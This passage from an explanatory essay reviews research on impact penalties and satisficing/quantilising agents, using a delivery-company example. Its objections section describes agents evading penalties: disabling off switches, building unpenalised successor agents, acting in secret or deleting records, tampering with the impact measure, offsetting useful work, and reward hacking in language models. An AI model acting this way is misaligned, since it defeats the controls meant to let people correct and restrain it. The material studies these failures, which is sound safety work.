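Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties in three main worlds: the sushi restaurant, the conveyor belt with the vase, and one where a box blocks the way to a goal. In the box world, the agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or a slightly longer route by pushing it aside.

The agents received a task reward minus the penalty. The researchers also used a hidden score that accounted for the side effect, scaled so that 1 meant desired behaviour and 0 meant undesired behaviour. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The next table shows how relative reachability performed with each baseline when γ was 0.99.

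| World | Unwanted behaviour | Hidden score with no penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the customer's food off the belt | 0.8 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | 0.98 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Pushing the box into the corner | 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

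Results for attainable utility preservation (AUP) followed nearly the same pattern. The simpler measure, which only checks whether the agent can return to the baseline, failed the box test with every baseline. Moving the box in either direction is irreversible, so both routes received the maximum penalty and the agent took the shorter one.

An agent with no penalty already did well in the sushi and vase worlds, so those worlds test whether a badly designed penalty makes an agent behave worse. Several penalties did. Only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents damage the agent would otherwise do. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each world and kept the one with the best hidden score. Their results show that a suitable weight existed, but not that designers could have found it without the hidden score.

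Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five worlds with the same weight, 0.67, in each. The agent earned 1 point for finishing the task, and the hidden score deducted 2 points for the side effect. Finishing the task with the side effect therefore scored −1, worse than doing nothing.

| World | Side effect | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
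| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet from reaching a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the Correction world, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling its off switch, so the best outcome is for it to leave the task unfinished. Relative reachability failed because it penalises only losses of ability, and an agent that stays switched on loses none. A version of AUP that penalised only losses also failed. In the Offset world, relative reachability failed because of its inaction baseline, and AUP failed too when it used that baseline. Turner and colleagues therefore expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it penalised gains as well as losses and used the stepwise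 baseline. The experiment is better evidence for those two design choices than for AUP's auxiliary goals.

The auxiliary goals worked surprisingly well given that the researchers generated them at random, and five were enough to stop the agent from trapping the crate. But the AUP agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version without the model passed four tests and disabled the off switch in the fifth. Raising the penalty's weight above 1 prevented this, but also stopped the agent from finishing the other tasks.

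Other researchers have tried telling the agent directly which effects are bad. In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) gave agents one score for the task and another for avoiding harm. In one of their worlds, an agent delivers two bottles. If it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance on each square of dropping one, and a dropped bottle breaks.

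The existing method for this world resembled an impact limit, in that the agent first had to reach a minimum score for avoiding harm and only then maximised its task score. Smith and colleagues instead used a curve that makes losses count much more than gains. In its basic form, a gain of *x* counts as ln(*x* + 1) and a loss of *x* as 1 − e^*x*. A loss of 1 then counts as −1.7 and a loss of 3 as −19.1, and offsetting the larger loss would take a gain of nearly 200 million. The agent learned faster with this curve than with the minimum score. A steep penalty is therefore a plausible substitute for a ceiling when nobody knows where to set one, but someone still has to supply the score for harm.

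Krakovna and colleagues describe another option, a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent may change some features of the world freely and asks its supervisor about others. They consider it promising but not yet general, because it requires the world to be described as a list of features.

### SafeLife

The grid worlds had dozens of states and usually one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced SafeLife, a benchmark for research on side effects. It has billions of states and is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. It can also destroy fragile green patterns without affecting its task reward.

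Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to this game. Random goals of the earlier kind would have taken far too long to learn, so they generated a single auxiliary goal in a different way:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps while the system recorded what was on the screen.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, learned to summarise each screen as a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
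3. Another network trained for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action.
4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task reward minus a penalty for changing that estimate. The penalty weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The researchers did not tell the system that green cells mattered. They measured the damage by comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with how the cells would have ended up without the agent. The next table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

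| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

On two tasks, the penalised agent performed better than the unpenalised one, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce task performance. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn. They note that a trade-off could still exist for an agent that already plays as well as possible.

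They also tested a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. On two of the three tasks without random yellow cells, an agent trained with this penalty did less damage than the AUP agent, but it earned less reward on all three. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward. AUP's main advantage was therefore that its agent could still do its task when the environment changed on its own.

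The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers chose AUP's settings on the first task, where side effects also fell most. In a second set of runs on that task with the same settings, the agent did just over half as much damage as the unpenalised one, rather than 28% as much. The difference may come from the randomly generated levels, since results varied considerably between sets of levels. The main comparison also tested every agent on the levels it had trained on.

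In further runs, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although every version of AUP still did less damage than the unpenalised agent. With a final weight of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and with higher weights it stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, although extra goals had helped in the small grid worlds. Turner and colleagues had no firm explanation for this.

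The penalty also had no effect during the first 1.1 million steps, while the system was learning what to penalise, and the agent could still make serious mistakes afterwards. That does no harm in a game, but a delivery agent couldn't learn this way on real roads.

### Language-model agents

SafeLife's agents learned to play one game from scratch. Language-model agents start with broad general knowledge, so recent tests can use other models' judgements or written rules instead of learned auxiliary goals.

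Overman and Bayati tested their overseer method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. At each step of one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about five possible actions for how well they served the player's aims. Five overseers, all running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The agent took the action with the highest score after the penalty. The method did not retrain the model. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps.

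| Setting | Rate of ethical violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target reduced violations by about two-fifths (the paper describes this as halving them) without reducing the reward. The strictest target removed most of the violations, but also most of the extra reward the agent earned compared with always playing safe.

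The method, however, relied on separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 to count the violations in each available action. Its baseline was the action with the fewest violations, so the penalty compared each action with one that a model had already identified as the most ethical. The penalty weight also rose after the counts revealed an avoidable violation. The experiment shows that weaker models can restrain a stronger one when something reliably detects the harm, but it does not show that the penalty could find harm that nobody was looking for.

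In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) applied a penalty while training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on TerminalBench, in which an agent carries out tasks by typing commands on a working computer system. Fixed rules flagged destructive commands, such as those that delete whole directories or databases.

The training method has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If four attempts all fail, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing. If one of the four also runs a destructive command and loses 1 point, the average falls to −0.25, which puts that attempt 0.75 below average and the other three 0.25 above it. In this simplified example, the model learns to avoid the command before it can do the task.

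An attempt that did nothing would also be 0.25 above average, so a penalty alone teaches the model to do nothing. When Li and Shi removed the task reward, the success rate fell to zero in every run. Their full method keeps the task reward, adds a reward for following the rules and starts with a few demonstrations of good behaviour.

Across five runs, the penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 per episode to 0.66. The agent took about 13 productive actions per episode with the penalty and about 4 without it, so it had not simply become passive. But it rarely succeeded in either case, with a success rate of 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the penalty would affect a capable model that could often succeed by taking a destructive shortcut.

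In simpler simulations of system administration and customer service, success stayed high while violations fell almost to zero. A chart of those results gives the number of runs as three in one place and five in another. A coding agent also ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers' direction, so an independent replication would be useful. Li and Shi wrote the rules by hand, so their penalty is closer to a list of forbidden actions than to a general measure of impact.

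*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a penalty for harming other teams on coding agents that did each other favours. The penalty reduced the harmful share of those favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, though the agents also helped each other slightly less.

### When the score is wrong about the task

In the grid worlds and SafeLife, the task reward was correct but incomplete. The designers wanted the agent to reach the goal or create grey cells, and the reward left out only the crate or the green patterns. Closing the city's roads is similar, because the parcels arrive on time and the harm falls on other traffic. A penalty that protects green patterns might also protect traffic, if it worked in a city.

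Cancelling late orders is a different kind of failure, because the learned score is inaccurate for the deliveries themselves. An impact penalty can still prevent it, but only because cancelling orders happens to have a high impact of 6. Suppose the agent thinks of a sixth plan, in which drivers mark parcels as delivered before bringing them to the door. This plan has a learned score of 9, a true value of −4 and an impact of only 1.

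With a penalty of weight λ, marking the parcels early scores 9 − λ, compared with 6 − 2λ for night shifts and 4 − λ for better routes, so it beats both at every weight. The agent closes the roads if λ is below 1/8, marks the parcels early if λ is between 1/8 and 9, and does nothing if λ is above 9. An impact ceiling does no better, because any ceiling low enough to exclude marking the parcels early also excludes every useful plan.

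Over-optimised language models often fail in this low-impact way. A padded or confidently wrong answer changes the world about as little as a good one, so an impact penalty would hardly affect the choice between them. All the failures in the 2022 gold-score experiments were of this kind.

Two of the recent experiments come closer to testing an agent with a wrong objective. In one, Overman and Bayati gave a coding agent a harmful objective on some tasks. Weaker overseers kept the rate of harmful results near a chosen target, but the agent solved fewer tasks. The method also adjusted the penalty weight using the true result of each task, which designers with only a learned score would not know.

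*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained language models on a learned reward model for clinical counselling and creative writing, and added penalties for particular bad habits at different points in training. One such habit was "circular pseudo-profound dialogue". On new prompts, the penalised habits were less common than after training on the reward model alone. The method directly tries to limit reward hacking, but it penalises named habits, not impact. The fall in those habits also doesn't show that the answers were better overall, since the models could have picked up other bad habits.

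Turner and colleagues make a more modest argument for impact penalties, which doesn't require the penalties to fix a wrong score. They expect designers to notice mistakes and correct the reward. The penalty is meant to keep the agent from doing anything irreversible before then, or from resisting the correction. On this view, early marking is a tolerable failure if the company soon finds out and can still deliver the parcels. The off-switch test supports part of the argument, but the experiments stop before anyone corrects the reward, so they don't measure how well the agent does afterwards.

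A direct test of whether limiting impact protects against over-optimisation would combine these experiments with the 2022 method of using a gold score. For example, researchers could simulate a delivery company, train a reward model on comparisons of ordinary plans, and keep two gold scores hidden, one for deliveries and one for effects on the rest of the city. The available plans would include high-impact disasters and low-impact cheats. Agents would search 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 plans with no penalty, with an impact penalty or under an impact ceiling. The researchers would have to set the penalty's weight and the ceiling before seeing either gold score.

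If the penalty only reduces side effects, the city's score should improve, but the delivery score should still fall as the agents search more plans. If it also protects against errors about the task, the delivery score should peak later or stop falling. The test would also need a group of agents with no penalty that search fewer plans. If they did as well as the penalised agents, the benefit would come from weaker optimisation rather than from measuring impact.

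## Objections to impact limits and the replies to them

Critics have given several reasons why impact limits could do well in such a test and still fail in a real city. Some problems come from particular formulas, so a better measure of impact might solve them. For example, an agent may undo its own good work, obstruct other people's plans, or build a second agent without a penalty. Other problems would affect any measure. It can be wrong about a plan, small impacts can add up, and much of what people want from a capable AI system involves a large impact. Whether a measure needs information about human values is harder to classify, because that depends on how much of this information designers can supply.

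### Undoing good work

Offsetting, as in the earlier example of the vase on the conveyor belt, can defeat the purpose of a task. Suppose a parcel would arrive tomorrow without the delivery agent. The agent earns 4 points for delivering it today, but loses half a point for every hour in which the world differs from how it would have been without the agent. If the parcel arrives ten hours early, the agent scores 4 − 5 = −1 points. If the agent takes the parcel back after an hour and redelivers it tomorrow, it scores 3.5.

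Lindner and colleagues attribute the problem to incomplete rewards. Designers reward the sign that a task is complete, in this case an early delivery. They usually don't reward the benefits that made the task worth doing, such as the customer having the parcel, because nobody can list them all. The penalty still applies to those benefits because they are changes to the world.

The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent gains nothing by deciding to take the parcel back later. But the agent can arrange the collection first. It books a courier to call at the customer's address, which changes very little while the parcel is still in the depot, and then delivers the parcel. Because the courier is already coming, the delivery makes a difference for only an hour. Designers could rule out the booking by forbidding any step that doesn't itself make a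 high score more likely, but an agent that could order "deliver and collect" as a single service would pass that check.

Looking ahead causes a further difficulty, because the agent usually does nothing after its current action in the simulated future. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent considering a jump can't plan its landing in such a simulation. They suggest simulating what the agent would really do next. The simulation could then include a delivery agent closing a door it had opened, but it could also include the agent taking back a parcel it had delivered, so offsetting might return.

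People can easily tell these two cases apart, which is some reason to hope that a formula could be written to do the same. The proposal to trace which effects follow from the goal is an attempt at such a formula.

### Obstructing other people

Suppose the council plans to open a cycle lane on the ring road next month. If the measure compares the city with its state on the day the agent started, the lane adds 3 to the agent's measured impact, although the agent had nothing to do with it. Flooding the council with objections might stop the lane and add only 1, so the agent has a reason to obstruct the council at any positive penalty weight. Comparing the city with how it would have been without the agent removes this incentive.

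People's reactions to the agent are harder to deal with. If the new routes work well, a newspaper might report on them and rival firms might copy them. These effects all count as impact because they would not happen without the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that even the news that an AI had done something could influence economic policy or the development of AI. An agent penalised for such effects has a reason to work in secret. The reason is stronger if impact is measured by how easily the AI can be detected, because deleting records would then reduce the penalty. Sealing the AI in a box would hide its existence, but customers would still notice the improved deliveries.

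Designers could instead have the impact measure ignore any effect that depends on another person's decision. The agent would have no reason to keep the newspaper quiet, but it also wouldn't be penalised for tricking an official into closing the roads. A good measure would have to distinguish informing the official from manipulating them, which requires some understanding of what people consider fair.

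### Successor agents

An agent can also avoid its penalty by leaving the work to another agent. Armstrong's series of posts *Subagents and impact measures* examines ways this can defeat an impact measure.

Suppose the delivery agent works for 100 days with a penalty weight of 1 and the stepwise baseline. If it runs night shifts every day, it earns 600 points and loses 200, for a total of 400. It could instead build a second agent with the same goal but no penalty, which we can suppose reduces its total by 50 points. From then on the first agent does nothing and loses no more points, because the penalty compares its actions with doing nothing. The second agent closes the roads every day, which earns the first agent 1,000 points, for a total of 950.

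*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* claims that a successor completely undermines every impact measure that uses the stepwise inaction baseline. A successor makes no difference if the measure instead compares the world with one in which the agent did nothing from the start, and counts changes to the world rather than changes in the agent's own abilities. This is because such a measure counts a closed road as impact whichever agent closes it.

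However, that baseline is also the one that rewards the agent for taking the parcel back. It also doesn't fully protect attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures the agent's own abilities, so an agent might keep those constant while its successor's abilities grew.

One reply is that the penalty could apply when the agent builds the successor. Suppose one of AUP's auxiliary goals is to reach any state other than the present one. If the successor goes on to change the world, this goal is achieved better than if the agent had built nothing, so the agent is penalised for building the successor. Armstrong answers in a comment on the post that this approach requires a general definition of a successor, which he thinks nobody can provide. A copy of the agent's program clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a contractor with standing instructions or a set of reprogrammed traffic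 lights does.

Armstrong adds that a penalty for building a successor is enough only if it outweighs the penalties the agent would avoid. In the delivery example, the agent scores 950 points with a successor and 400 without one, so the penalty would have to exceed 550. A measure that forecast all 100 days of road closures would add a large enough penalty, 900 points. But Armstrong also notes that a successor may have very fine control over the auxiliary rewards, so it might keep the measured changes small.

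An agent that can modify itself may not need a successor to get around the penalty, *R*. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the AI calculates *R* using its own probability estimates, so changing how it makes those estimates could change the penalty. If its program defined impact as the output of a particular box, the agent could tamper with the box. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an agent committed to low impact should want its future versions to share that commitment. They expect agents to try to change any goal that isn't a true utility function, and they hope to find a way to write the penalty as one.

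### How much a measure has to include about human values

A measure of impact that includes nothing about human values may not distinguish a useful plan from a disaster. Suppose it defines impact as the share of 1,000 variables that change. People care about ten of them, and the other 990 are the positions of air molecules. Night shifts, the useful plan, change all 990 positions but none of the ten, so their impact is 0.99. Closing the roads, the disaster, changes all 1,000 variables, so its impact is 1.

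If the agent can only close the roads, use night shifts or do nothing, it closes the roads at any penalty weight below 10 and does nothing at any weight above 10. Night shifts score better than closing the roads only at weights above 400, where doing nothing scores better than both.

A contributor to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion Turner started, lists irrelevant factors like these as their greatest concern. A coarser view of the world would help, because an agent that couldn't perceive air molecules couldn't count them. But it might also fail to notice poisonous gas in a room.

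Chaotic systems such as the weather pose a similar problem. Lindner and colleagues argue that if the world is very sensitive to ordinary actions such as moving, a penalty weight high enough to prevent real damage may also stop the agent from doing anything. Sensitivity to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, matters less because the agent can do most of its work without them. Better prediction makes the problem worse, since an agent that could trace how a van affected next month's weather would count every change as impact. Limiting the agent's ability to predict would also make it worse at avoiding harm, and an advanced agent might develop a more detailed view of the world on its own.

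They recommend Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of particular histories. Suppose the chance of rain on a certain day next month is 30% with or without the agent. If a tiny difference is enough to make the weather in two simulated histories unrelated, it will rain in exactly one of them 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A measure that compares the histories would attribute all these differences to the agent, but one that compares probabilities would find no impact. The second measure would still detect a machine that raised the chance of a hurricane from 0.1% to 50%. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that used this approach. It also has the weakness described earlier, that an agent can do damage without changing the overall probability of damage.

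Another contributor to the same discussion suspects that a usable impact measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge outcomes. Designers who had that description could learn people's values directly and would not need the measure. The best reply is that a measure doesn't have to be value-neutral, only easier to design than a full account of human values. For example, people may find it easier to judge how different two outcomes are than to judge which is better.

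Information about values can also come from sources besides ratings. Lindner and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Rohin Shah and others that infers what people care about from how they have already arranged their surroundings. For instance, the absence of barriers on a busy road is some evidence that people want it open. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests that knowledge of side effects could also transfer between tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Designers could then spread the work of developing a good measure over many agents.

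This reply works well for familiar kinds of damage. It is weaker for new technologies, which people have not had a chance to arrange to their liking, and for bad conditions that people have been unable to change. In 2019 Shah expected a strong trade-off among three goals: making a measure independent of human values, preventing every catastrophe, and leaving the agent able to do useful work. If he is right, independence from human values seems the easiest of these to give up.

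### Errors in the measure

An impact measure that includes human values is still a proxy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that designers' real aim is to avoid harm to others, so an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Scoring a harmful plan as low-impact is a more dangerous error than penalising a harmless side effect.

Suppose the delivery company's measure counts only changes in traffic. If the agent cancels every order likely to be late, some vans stay in the depot and little else changes on the roads. The plan's impact is then 1 instead of 6, so it scores 9 − λ, which is higher than the scores for better routes and night shifts at every weight λ.

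| Weight λ | Plan the agent chooses | True value *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/8 | Close the city's roads to other traffic | −60 |
| 1/8 to 9 | Cancel every order likely to be late | −10 |
| Above 9 | Do nothing | 0 |

The arithmetic is the same as for marking parcels as delivered too early, but that plan did have a low impact. Cancelling the orders has a large impact that the measure does not count, and no choice of weight can correct this mistake. A ceiling of 2 would also allow the plan.

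As with the filters in the paramedic algorithm, such mistakes become more likely to matter as the agent considers more plans. Suppose every harmful plan has a true impact of 6 and a higher learned score than any harmless plan. If the measure's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each harmful plan has about a one in 32,000 chance of a measured impact below a ceiling of 2. An agent that considers 1,000 harmful plans has a 3% chance of finding one that the ceiling fails to exclude. The chance rises to 27% with 10,000 plans and 96% with 100,000.

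Using several measures can help a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that loopholes quickly become harder for an AI to find as variables are added, because it has to satisfy all the constraints at once. If a plan in this example had to pass two measures with independent errors, its chance of passing both would be about one in a billion. An agent with 100,000 plans to choose from would have about a 0.01% chance of finding one that passed both. But real measures may share errors. For example, a second measure that also counted only traffic would make the same mistake about cancelled orders.

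Designers can also look for mistakes before the agent acts. Lindner and colleagues compare this to testing a financial trading system on historical data and deliberately extreme inputs. The delivery company could search for plans with a high learned score and a low measured impact, then show them to people. A plan to cancel orders would rank near the top, and most people would see the problem. This check becomes less reliable when plans are too complicated for people to understand.

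Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the agent should ask its designer for feedback when its measured impact is high. This would help when the measure exaggerates the impact of a good plan, but the agent wouldn't ask about cancelling orders, because the measured impact would be only 1.

The objection shows that an impact limit can't guarantee safety. But even this faulty measure helps, since for most weights below 9 the agent cancels orders instead of closing the roads.

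### Small impacts that add up

If a ceiling of 2 applies to each action separately, the delivery agent could close the city's roads in ten stages, each with an impact of 0.9. A penalty is harder to evade this way, because the penalties for the ten stages add up to the penalty for a single impact of 9. Designers could also apply the ceiling to the agent's total impact over a year, but useful work would count towards that total too. If night shifts had an impact of 2 each day, a yearly allowance of 100 would run out after 50 days.

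The problem is harder with many agents. Suppose 500 firms each have a delivery agent that puts ten more vans on the road. No single agent changes the traffic much, but 5,000 extra vans could block the ring road.

Armstrong and Levinstein list this problem themselves. They propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. That could stop the AIs from relying on one another to carry out a harmful plan, but it doesn't seem to prevent a traffic jam that none of them planned. They call this solution a patch, and warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

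A city could cap the total number of vans and give each firm a share, much as governments set fishing quotas. This would require an authority with power over every firm, and no impact measure can create one.

Paul Christiano raises a broader version of the problem in a passage that Turner quotes in his list of reasons for pessimism. Christiano worries that AI will make the world change faster and faster until people depend on AI systems and can no longer understand or steer events. This could happen without any AI having a larger impact than its designers intended. People would want AI to help negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage other AI systems, all of which are large effects. Christiano therefore asks in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the good ones.

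He thinks low impact would be a sensible aim if everyone had decided not to transform the world with AI and the main danger was doing so by accident. But he considers that situation unlikely.

*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* argues that impact penalties are meant to help stop an AI from taking catastrophic actions, and that some critics blame them for failing to do things they were never meant to do. This is a reasonable defence of research on impact, but the paper accepts that limiting each agent would not solve the problem Christiano describes.

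### Useful work with large effects

A cure for a common cancer would change hospitals, pensions and millions of lives, so an agent that had to keep its impact low might refuse to look for one. Murray cites Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that gets rid of cancer by killing everyone. A limit on impact strict enough to rule out the killing could also rule out the cure, because both would have an enormous impact.

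Armstrong and Levinstein reply that people can often describe the large effect they want, even if they can't list all the harmful ones. Designers can then exempt that effect from the penalty. The simplest version, described earlier, exempts the content of a message, but the message can still be dangerous.

Another version exempts a successful result from the penalty. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. A year later, the owners announce whether the chosen stock has outperformed all the others. The penalty compares worlds where the AI was on and its stock won with worlds where the AI was off and the random pick won, which had a one in 1,000 chance of happening.

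The AI can therefore make this success much more likely without a penalty, but it is still penalised for anything that would not have followed from a lucky pick, such as taking control of the stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump". They use the announcement because it is easier to define than becoming rich. The announcement would be a dangerous goal, since an AI could force the owners to make it, but it is a fair sign of success in a world where the AI is off.

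A laboratory could try the same method by having an AI choose among a thousand candidate drugs. The method is less suitable for a cure that nobody could plausibly find by luck, because Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably likely. The comparison is then with a fairly ordinary world.

They also describe a way for two low-impact AIs to produce one large effect. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and people need two coordinates to aim a laser at it. One AI, Alice, supplies the first coordinate, and another, Bob, supplies the second. Each AI cares only about worlds where the other is off.

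If Bob's coordinate were missing, the laser would miss, so Alice's correct answer would have little impact. The same is true of Bob's answer if Alice's were missing. Both therefore give the correct coordinate, and the laser hits the asteroid. If Alice tried to escape or hid something dangerous in her answer, that would have a large impact even with Bob off, so her penalty would discourage it. The method deliberately relies on the fact that small impacts can add up.

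Having each AI assume that the other is off fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other. Each would have to act as though the other were off while observing that it was on, and its behaviour could become unpredictable. Armstrong and Levinstein consider having each AI learn a general idea of low impact from worlds where the other is off, and then apply it everywhere. But the rule "do nothing if the other AI is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" also has a low impact in those worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude such rules.

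These methods suit jobs where people know exactly what large effect they want and can organise the work around it. They are less useful for a general assistant that has to handle unexpected requests. Another contributor to the discussion Turner started argues that AUP aims only to prevent catastrophes, so an AI that was safe only because of AUP would be unsuitable for everyday work such as inventing a better widget. Such an AI might still be worth using to reduce the risk of human extinction, because people might accept lesser damage for that purpose.

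Users may also prefer systems without limits, since a restrained delivery agent could lose business to an unrestrained one. Turner notes that safety measures can require more computing power and more time to program and train, so competition encourages developers to cut corners. If developers could build powerful AI but relied on impact limits to keep it safe, the first to set the limit too high or remove it could cause a disaster for everyone. A measure that needed less computing power and time would reduce the temptation to cut corners, but only laws or agreements could stop a developer from leaving it out.

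### The case for restraint as an aim

Impact limits may be worthwhile even when an agent has correctly learned what its owner wants. Suppose the owner of the delivery company wants to drive every competitor out of the city. An agent that understood this perfectly would be more dangerous to everyone else, but a limit on its impact could still protect them.

Two of the virtues that Murray recommends conflict in this case. He suggests that a machine's version of piety would be devotion to the person it acts for. That devotion would lead the agent to help the owner, but temperance would hold it back.

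Some supporters of restraint conclude that it is a better aim than alignment, by which they mean building AI systems that share their operators' goals. If alignment succeeded, whoever controlled a very powerful system could impose one set of values on the future, and most people would probably not fully share those values. Even a fair attempt to combine everyone's values could make some views permanent that people would otherwise have abandoned later.

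A restrained system could pursue goals that it can finish, such as finding a cure for a particular disease, but would not pursue goals for which more is always better, such as maximising profit. It would have less reason to seize resources or power, so more people could keep influencing the future, and a badly chosen goal would do less damage.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a simpler argument for caution. The world already suits people's preferences fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. This is a good reason for an agent to hold back when it is unsure what a plan will do. It is less persuasive when present conditions are terrible, as they are for someone dying of cancer.

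The argument gives good reason not to rely on alignment alone, and it doesn't require anyone to settle which values are right. But restraint has its own difficulties. Suppose one agent has the limited task of writing a plan to maximise the delivery company's profit, and another has the limited task of carrying it out. Each can finish its task, but together they could do as much harm as an unrestrained agent.

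Systems with impact limits might be unable to stop a system without them, because stopping it could require a large impact. An agent also has to be aligned enough to respect its limits, so impact limits can't replace alignment entirely.

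## Limiting how hard an agent optimises

Designers can limit how strongly the learned score determines which plan an agent picks, instead of limiting the agent's impact on the world. An impact ceiling doesn't stop early marking, the plan in which drivers mark parcels as delivered before bringing them to the door, because its impact is only 1. An agent that gives the learned score less influence might rarely choose this plan despite its score of 9, even if nobody has measured its impact.

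### Settling for a good enough score

Murray mentions satisficing as an alternative to maximising. The economist Herbert Simon used the term in 1956 for accepting an option that meets a set standard.

Suppose the delivery agent accepts any plan with a learned score of at least 5. Night shifts qualify, but so do cancelling orders and closing the roads. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post by Armstrong, points out that the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify which option an agent picks when several are good enough. If the delivery agent picks one of the three at random, the average true value is about −22. If it considers familiar plans first and stops at the first acceptable one, it chooses night shifts. The agent's safety therefore depends on the order in which it considers plans, which the target score doesn't determine.

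Armstrong's own objection is that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser. An agent can often reach its target easily by rewriting itself as a maximiser, since a maximiser's expected utility is at least as high as a satisficer's. Another commenter illustrates this with a game show in which an agent wants an average of at least 9 paperclips. The show starts with a coin toss. If the agent loses, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers 9, then 10 if the agent turns down the 9. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects an average of 8.5. A maximiser would wait for the 10 and so expects 9, which means the satisficer can reach its target by becoming a maximiser.

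An agent that settled its whole strategy in advance could decide to refuse the 9 without rewriting itself. Armstrong accepts this but concludes that such an agent already behaves like a maximiser. Other commenters reply that a satisficer has no need to change if it already expects to reach its target. They are right, so the post's title is slightly too strong. But a satisficer in that position is indifferent to the change, so it might still become a maximiser if that were the first acceptable plan it found. Armstrong also considers requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the target in future. He thinks the agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, because its expectations can't fall if it learns nothing more.

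Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "satisficer". Armstrong's agent aims for an *expected* utility that reaches a target. With a target of 9 paperclips, it would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is 10. An agent whose utility stops rising at 9 paperclips would reject that gamble. But this agent is a maximiser with a capped utility function, and it still has a reason to keep raising its chance of success, like the delivery agent that closed the roads to make a perfect day more likely.

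### Quantilisers

A quantiliser has an explicit rule for choosing among good options. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). Her motivating example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

The designers first choose a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary practice. It could describe what human dispatchers do. The agent then ranks the actions by learned score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the base probability, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

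Suppose dispatchers do nothing 30% of the time, improve routes 40% of the time, use night shifts 28% of the time, cancel all the late orders 1.9% of the time and close the roads 0.1% of the time. With *q* = 0.3, the agent keeps only the last three options, which add up to 30%. Dividing each of their probabilities by 0.3 gives a 93.3% chance of night shifts, a 6.3% chance of cancelling orders and a 0.3% chance of closing the roads.

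| Fraction kept, *q* | Average learned score | Average true value | Chance of cancelling orders or closing the roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the dispatchers) | 3.46 | 2.75 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 4.94 | 3.93 | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 6.20 | 3.83 | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 6.61 | 1.50 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 9.05 | −12.50 | 100% |

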